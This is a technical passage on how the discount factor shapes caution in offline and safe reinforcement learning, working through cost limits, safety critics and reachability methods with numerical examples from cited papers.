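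Each of these results is an average over only three random seeds. Many of the differences are so large that this hardly matters, but the medium-maze result is weak evidence, because the gap is 2.6 points and the reported spreads are about 2. Hu and colleagues also chose γ separately for some tasks and algorithms. If they used test scores to choose it, the results show what a well-chosen γ can achieve, not what a designer without access to the environment would get.

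### Where a shorter horizon does least harm

An uncertainty penalty shrinks as data accumulate, but the bias from a low γ remains. Suppose the robot can collect a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after 60 steps. The later reward is worth 5.5 now at γ = 0.99 but only 0.46 at γ = 0.95, so at γ = 0.95 the robot takes the immediate reward however much data it has. It prefers the later reward only when γ is above about 0.962. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon, which can include methods other than lowering γ, can make the optimal policy impossible to identify from offline data.

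In any environment with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stops changing once γ exceeds a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor. Raising γ further gains nothing and adds estimation error. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, examined how this threshold changes when the agent can't see the full state. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. As the agent saw less, both the Blackwell discount factor and the loss from planning over a short horizon tended to fall. An agent that saw the same observation everywhere could use γ = 0.

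Lefebvre and Durand's bound on that loss, which depends on how much state values vary and how much the agent's actions can change the next state, explains why. When several states look alike, the agent's actions have less effect on what it will observe next, so planning far ahead helps less. They also trained agents online to balance a pole on a cart. With exact sensors, the highest γ they tried, 0.98, did best. With moderately noisy sensors, a lower γ could do better, and with very noisy ones, no agent learned the task.

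*Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) studies offline learning when part of the environment, called the inputs, is beyond the agent's control. A hospital that allocates beds, for instance, can't control how many patients arrive. The paper's bound on the loss has the familiar h_e − h, with the Blackwell discount factor as γ_e, plus a term that grows with the error in the model of the inputs and with how much the inputs matter. A designer who can predict some inputs better than others may therefore want a different γ for each. Lefebvre and Durand also prove that similar inputs have similar best discount factors if the loss is a strongly convex function of γ.

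Lefebvre and Durand tested the idea on another cart and pole. The cart receives a reward of 0.5 per step in a safe zone in the middle, 1.25 in a high-reward zone to one side, and −0.25 elsewhere. Under two of the four inputs, the high-reward zone stays in place. Under the other two, it changes sides with a probability of 90% at every step. The agents learned offline with MOPO's algorithm, using a model that incorrectly kept the high-reward zone fixed. Lefebvre and Durand trained ten agents for each of five discount factors between 0.92 and 0.99 and evaluated each agent 100 times. When the zone was fixed, agents with longer horizons did better because they would cross the penalized area to reach it. When it moved, long horizons could lead to catastrophic scores.

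MOPO's uncertainty penalty probably gave little protection here, because the agents took the false assumption about the pay zone as given instead of learning it from data. A lower γ needs no estimate of uncertainty, so it can protect an agent against errors that an uncertainty estimate would miss, such as a wrong assumption shared by every model in an ensemble. But it protected the agents only by making them short-sighted, and the same low γ reduced their reward when the zone was fixed.

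Giving each state its own γ could avoid that drawback, but Lefebvre and Durand note that tuning so many discount factors is difficult. They point to an alternative by Rathnam and colleagues (2024), which keeps one horizon for all states and adjusts the estimated transitions more strongly where the agent is less certain of them.

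## How the horizon changes caution in safe reinforcement learning

Using a lower γ for rewards amounts to planning for a small chance of disaster at every step, but using a lower γ for harm has the opposite effect. Safe reinforcement learning usually counts harm as a cost, separate from reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. If the agent discounts cost by γ, the total equals the expected cost of a run that has a 1−γ chance of ending after each step, with no further harm, and lowering γ raises that chance.

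### From a limit per episode to a discounted limit

Designers often set the cost limit for a whole episode. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated navigation tasks in which the agent may incur a total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps. That is an average of 0.025 per step, so the matching limit on discounted cost is 0.025 × H, or 2.5 at γ = 0.99 and 0.25 at γ = 0.9.

This conversion is exact only if costs arrive at a steady rate. Suppose each collision costs 1. A robot that collides at each of its first five steps and never again has a discounted cost of 4.9 at γ = 0.99, which exceeds the discounted limit of 2.5, although its total cost of 5 is well under 25. A robot that collides at every step from step 600 onwards has a total cost of 400 but meets the discounted limit, because its discounted cost is only 0.24.

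Keeping the limit at 25 while discounting the cost would be much worse. At γ = 0.99, it would allow a collision every four steps, or about 250 per episode. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost can never exceed 10, so the limit would have no effect.

### A long horizon can leave only inaction

A cautious agent adds a margin, β√U, to its estimated cost and requires the total to stay within the limit. The limit grows in proportion to H, so a longer horizon makes the agent more restrictive if √U grows faster than H. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, β is 1, and the agent estimates that a policy will have zero cost. For each of the three penalties for uncertain transitions, the table shows how many observations of each action the agent needs before that policy satisfies a limit of 0.025H.

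| Penalty | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H²/√n | 160,000 | 16 million | 1.6 billion |
| H^1.5/√(2n) | 8,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| H/(2√n) | 400 | 400 | 400 |

If only the costs are uncertain and their errors are independent, a longer horizon makes the limit easier to satisfy. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for a single cost, the robot needs 22 observations at γ = 0.9 and 3 at γ = 0.99.

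Calling the attendant has no cost and no uncertainty, so it always satisfies the limit. Under the first two penalties, it may be the only option that does. A large enough reward could outweigh the penalty in the earlier examples, but not here, because the constraint doesn't include reward.

### A short horizon can hide delayed harm

A hazard 50 steps away keeps 61% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and 0.5% at γ = 0.9. This drop in γ cuts the hazard's weight by a factor of more than a hundred but shrinks the limit only by a factor of ten.

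Suppose a robot faces a corridor that ends in a staircase 50 steps ahead, and falling down it has a cost of 40, which exceeds the episode's limit of 25. At γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is 24, nearly ten times the discounted limit of 2.5, so the robot stays out of the corridor. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 0.21, just under the limit of 0.25, so the robot may enter. If it checks again at every step, the discounted cost will exceed the limit two steps later, but the robot can avoid the fall only if it can still turn back.

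Discounting shrinks the uncertainty about a distant hazard in the same way. A designer using γ = 0.9 would have to multiply β by about 12 to give uncertainty about the staircase the influence it has at γ = 0.99, which would make the robot far too cautious about nearby uncertainty. So a lower γ can make an agent less restrictive about uncertainty that builds up over many steps and less careful about harm that comes late. Whether a lower γ makes the agent safer depends on when the harm would occur.

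### Giving risk its own discount factor

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, discount risk separately from reward. Their agent has a task policy, which it trains only on reward, and a recovery policy, which it trains to reduce risk. A network called a safety critic estimates the risk of each action:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1−c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and a violation ends the episode. With γ_risk = 1, Q_risk would be the probability of ever violating a constraint. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold ε_risk, the recovery policy acts instead.

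A violation that is certain to happen in k steps has a risk of γ_risk^k, so an accurate critic triggers the recovery policy only when k is small enough for γ_risk^k to exceed ε_risk. The table gives the settings for the version that plans its recovery with a learned model, except for the physical robot, which used a model-free version. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Task | γ_risk | ε_risk | Earliest warning of a certain violation |
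|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Maze from images | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 steps |
| Physical robot avoiding obstacles | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps |

These horizons are very short. Thananjeyan and colleagues explain that raising γ_risk lets the critic detect hazards earlier, but if it is too high, the risk estimates "bleed" through the state-action space, making safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart. They show this with maps of the critic's estimates in the navigation tasks.

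The high risk estimates that come with a long horizon may be partly accurate. If a policy has a 2% chance of a violation at each step in every state, the discounted risk is 0.07 at γ_risk = 0.8 and 0.66 at γ_risk = 0.99. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would never act at γ_risk = 0.8 and would always act at γ_risk = 0.99. A long horizon can therefore make the agent too cautious even when it has no epistemic uncertainty.

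To account for uncertainty, the agent trains two safety critics and uses the higher estimate. The margin this adds passes through the same recursion, so γ_risk also determines how far it spreads. Reward has its own discount factor, but Thananjeyan and colleagues don't give its value.

In six simulated tasks, with ten seeds each, their method's ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. They tuned γ_risk and ε_risk for each task to maximize this ratio, then reported results for a range of ε_risk values with γ_risk fixed. The tuned values are indirect evidence that short horizons suit these tasks, where a robot can usually avoid an obstacle within a few steps. But the results don't show how the number of violations changes with γ_risk.

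Some warnings may have come too late. In the block-lifting task, 98% of the violations happened when the recovery policy was already in control. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that they attribute late warnings to the recovery policy in their breakdown, so this figure could reflect poor recovery, too short a horizon, or both. On the physical robot, however, no violation happened under the recovery policy, which means the critic missed the danger altogether.

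### Using the worst moment instead of the total

For some hazards, what matters is whether the agent ever enters an unsafe state. Let ℓ(s) measure the danger in a state, positive if the state is unsafe and negative if it is safe. The safety value is then the highest danger that the agent will reach, and without discounting it obeys:

V(s) = max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

This equation is a poor basis for learning. Suppose the robot stays in one room forever and the danger there is −1. The correct value is −1, but every number above −1 also solves the equation, so an initial estimate of 5 would never change.

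Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solve this problem by adding a discount factor. For a fixed policy and deterministic transitions, *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives their equation as:

V(s) = (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ max{ℓ(s), V(s′)}

With discounting, −1 is the only solution in the single room, and every update multiplies the error in the estimate by γ. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for discounting when the agent must also withstand the worst possible disturbances.

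Taking a maximum changes how errors combine. If every estimate of ℓ is wrong by at most 0.1, then V is wrong by at most 0.1 at any γ, because the errors don't add up over the steps. A long horizon therefore doesn't inflate this kind of uncertainty. (If a network adds an error of its own at each bootstrapping step, those errors can still build up to H times the size of one.)

But γ affects which states count as safe. Suppose the danger is −1 in every room until an unavoidable hazard k steps ahead, where it is 1 from then on. Applying the equation k times gives:

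V = 2γᵏ − 1

The correct value of V is 1 at every distance from the hazard. At γ = 0.9, V is positive only within 6 steps of the hazard, so the agent would classify any room farther away as safe. The agent detects the danger from up to 68 steps away at γ = 0.99 and up to 692 steps away at γ = 0.999.

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value. A designer can therefore start training with a lower γ, where errors shrink quickly, and then raise it towards 1. Fisac and colleagues checked their method against analytic and numerical solutions and used it to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

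*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes earlier discounted equations for changing the meaning of the safety value in this way. It proposes a discounted equation that preserves the boundary between positive and negative values. In its numerical experiments, the boundaries match those of standard solvers.

Another solution is to let γ affect the value but not the decision. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent receives a value only when it first reaches a known safe region without a violation on the way. Discounting favors earlier arrival but doesn't change which states have a positive value, so an agent that checks only whether the value is positive gets the same result at any γ. A threshold of 0.1 would make the result depend on γ, because an agent that is sure to arrive in 50 steps has a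 value of 0.61 at γ = 0.99 but 0.005 at γ = 0.9. In a random environment, however, a positive value shows only that safe arrival is possible, even if it is very unlikely.

### Overestimating the probability of failure

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a safety critic to overestimate risk on purpose. The agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the estimated probability of failure is at most

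(1−γ)(χ − F)

where χ is the failure rate that the designer allows and F is the rate in the previous round of training. The factor 1−γ divides the remaining allowance by H. With χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.002 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0002 at γ = 0.99.

Their upper bound on the failure rate after a policy update includes a term that grows with the square of the effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ). The term is √(2δ)γH² times the largest change in expected risk in any state under the new policy, where δ limits how far one update can change the policy. For δ = 0.01, the value they used, the multiplier is 13 at γ = 0.9 and 1,400 at γ = 0.99. The term can be canceled if the critic overestimates risk, but at γ = 0.99 the overestimate would have to be 14 times the largest change in risk. If that change were 0.1, the critic would have to overestimate risk by 1.4, even though a probability can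 only range from 0 to 1.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a critic that heavily overestimates risk might reject every action, so the agent would stop. Their agent therefore draws at most 100 actions and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. They note that this fallback breaks the safety guarantee early in training, when the critic is inaccurate.

The main experiments use γ = 0.99 and vary χ. A stricter χ led to fewer failures and slower learning, and some failures occurred even at χ = 0. Performance was nearly the same whether the weight on the overestimation term, which sets the strength of pessimism, was 0.05, 0.5 or 5. This is perhaps because an agent that often falls back on the safest available action only needs to rank actions correctly by safety. If so, the size of the overestimate, which grows with the horizon, matters less to the algorithm's performance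 than to its theory.

### Adjusting the penalty from observed cost

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of every step. The agent must keep the following sum under its limit:

E[Σ γᵗ(c + κu)]

Here u is the model's uncertainty at each step and κ is the penalty coefficient. Cost and uncertainty have the same discount factor, and the sum adds standard deviations rather than variances.

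In their theory, the coefficient includes an upper bound on the discounted cost. This bound is H if no single cost exceeds 1, so the penalty again scales with H². Their smallest test uses an 8 × 8 grid with four actions, γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 0.1. Even if the limit refers to the average cost per step, the agent would need nearly 80 million observations of every action in every state before a policy with an estimated cost of zero qualified as safe at 95% confidence. At γ = 0.9 it would need about 640,000 observations of each, still far more than the 15,000 samples it collected in total.

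Ma and colleagues recognize that the theoretical penalty may leave no policy that satisfies the limit, so they use a much smaller penalty. In the grid, they start with a high κ, such as 10, and halve it until some policy qualifies. After each episode, they change κ in proportion to the observed cost minus the limit, raising it when the cost was above the limit and lowering it when the cost was below. In 100 random grids, the agent with adaptive κ never broke the limit during training. With κ fixed at 0.1, the agent broke the limit 0.7 times on average and earned about 8% less reward.

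They also trained a simulated half-cheetah with a limit on its speed. The table shows results after 100 episodes.

| κ | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |

At κ = 10, the robot satisfied the limit by hardly moving. At a fixed κ, a longer horizon could have the same effect if the summed penalty grew faster than the limit. An adaptive κ would then fall until the agent could act again. But like β, an adaptive κ has the same value in every state, and it rises only after the agent has incurred too much cost. In a car-racing task that allowed no skidding, the adaptive agent broke the limit in 93 episodes, compared with 30 at κ = 1, although it earned more than three times as much reward.

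Ma and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for both reward and cost, but didn't discount costs that could only be 0 or 1, so that the total for an episode would be easy to interpret. The planner imposed a much shorter horizon of 30 steps for the half-cheetah and 12 for the car. At γ = 0.99, the weights of 30 steps sum to 26, so a constant penalty accumulated to about a quarter of what it would reach over an endless run. Hazards beyond the last planned step had no weight.

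Discounting can also reduce the effect of late harm on the feedback that adjusts κ. At γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 of an episode has a weight of 0.7% in the observed total, so κ would hardly respond to it. Ma and colleagues didn't vary the discount factor or the planning horizon, so their results show the effect of the penalty's size but not of its horizon.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

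The agent in *ActSafe* keeps a set of models that fit its data and accepts a policy only if the policy's worst-case cost across those models stays under the limit. Over T steps, this cost can't exceed the maximum possible total, T times the largest one-step cost, but an H² penalty can.

The theory covers episodes of T steps without discounting. The agent starts with policies known to be safe and adds a new policy if it is close enough to one already accepted. If the two policies' actions differ by a small amount x at every step, the agent must allow for extra cost that grows as T²x, because a difference at any step can affect the cost of all later steps. The cost limit typically grows only in proportion to T. The differences must then shrink as 1/T, so the agent has to expand its safe set in smaller increments when episodes are longer.

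As and colleagues prove that a number of exploratory episodes proportional to T⁶/ε² is enough for the agent to get within ε of the best policy it can safely reach. This leaves out two factors that grow with the number of episodes. Without those factors, doubling the horizon T multiplies the number of episodes by 64, or by 16 if ε also doubles. This is an upper bound, so the agent may need far fewer.

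For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the worst-case model with a penalty on each step's cost, as Ma and colleagues do, and discount cost and penalty by the same γ. They also draw each imagined next state from a randomly chosen member of an ensemble, which understates recurring errors, as in the single room with a 1% chance of getting stuck. The penalty instead overstates errors, because it adds standard deviations. As and colleagues tune the penalty's coefficient by experiment, which may balance the understatement and overstatement at one horizon but not at another.

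In two simple control tasks, the cautious agent incurred no cost while exploring, whereas a version that relied on its average model did. The cautious agent also ended with less reward. In the navigation tasks, it first collected 200,000 steps of data without having to be safe. It then broke the cost limit much less than earlier methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. These comparisons support pessimism about the model, but As and colleagues didn't vary the horizon, and they don't give the value of γ or explain how they apply a limit of 25 per episode to a discounted sum.

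A limited search found no experiment with any of these methods that changed only the horizon for cost, or for uncertainty about cost, and counted the resulting violations. Such an experiment would have to convert the cost limit each time γ changed. Otherwise, lowering γ would also loosen the limit, and any extra violations would be weak evidence about the effect of the horizon itself.
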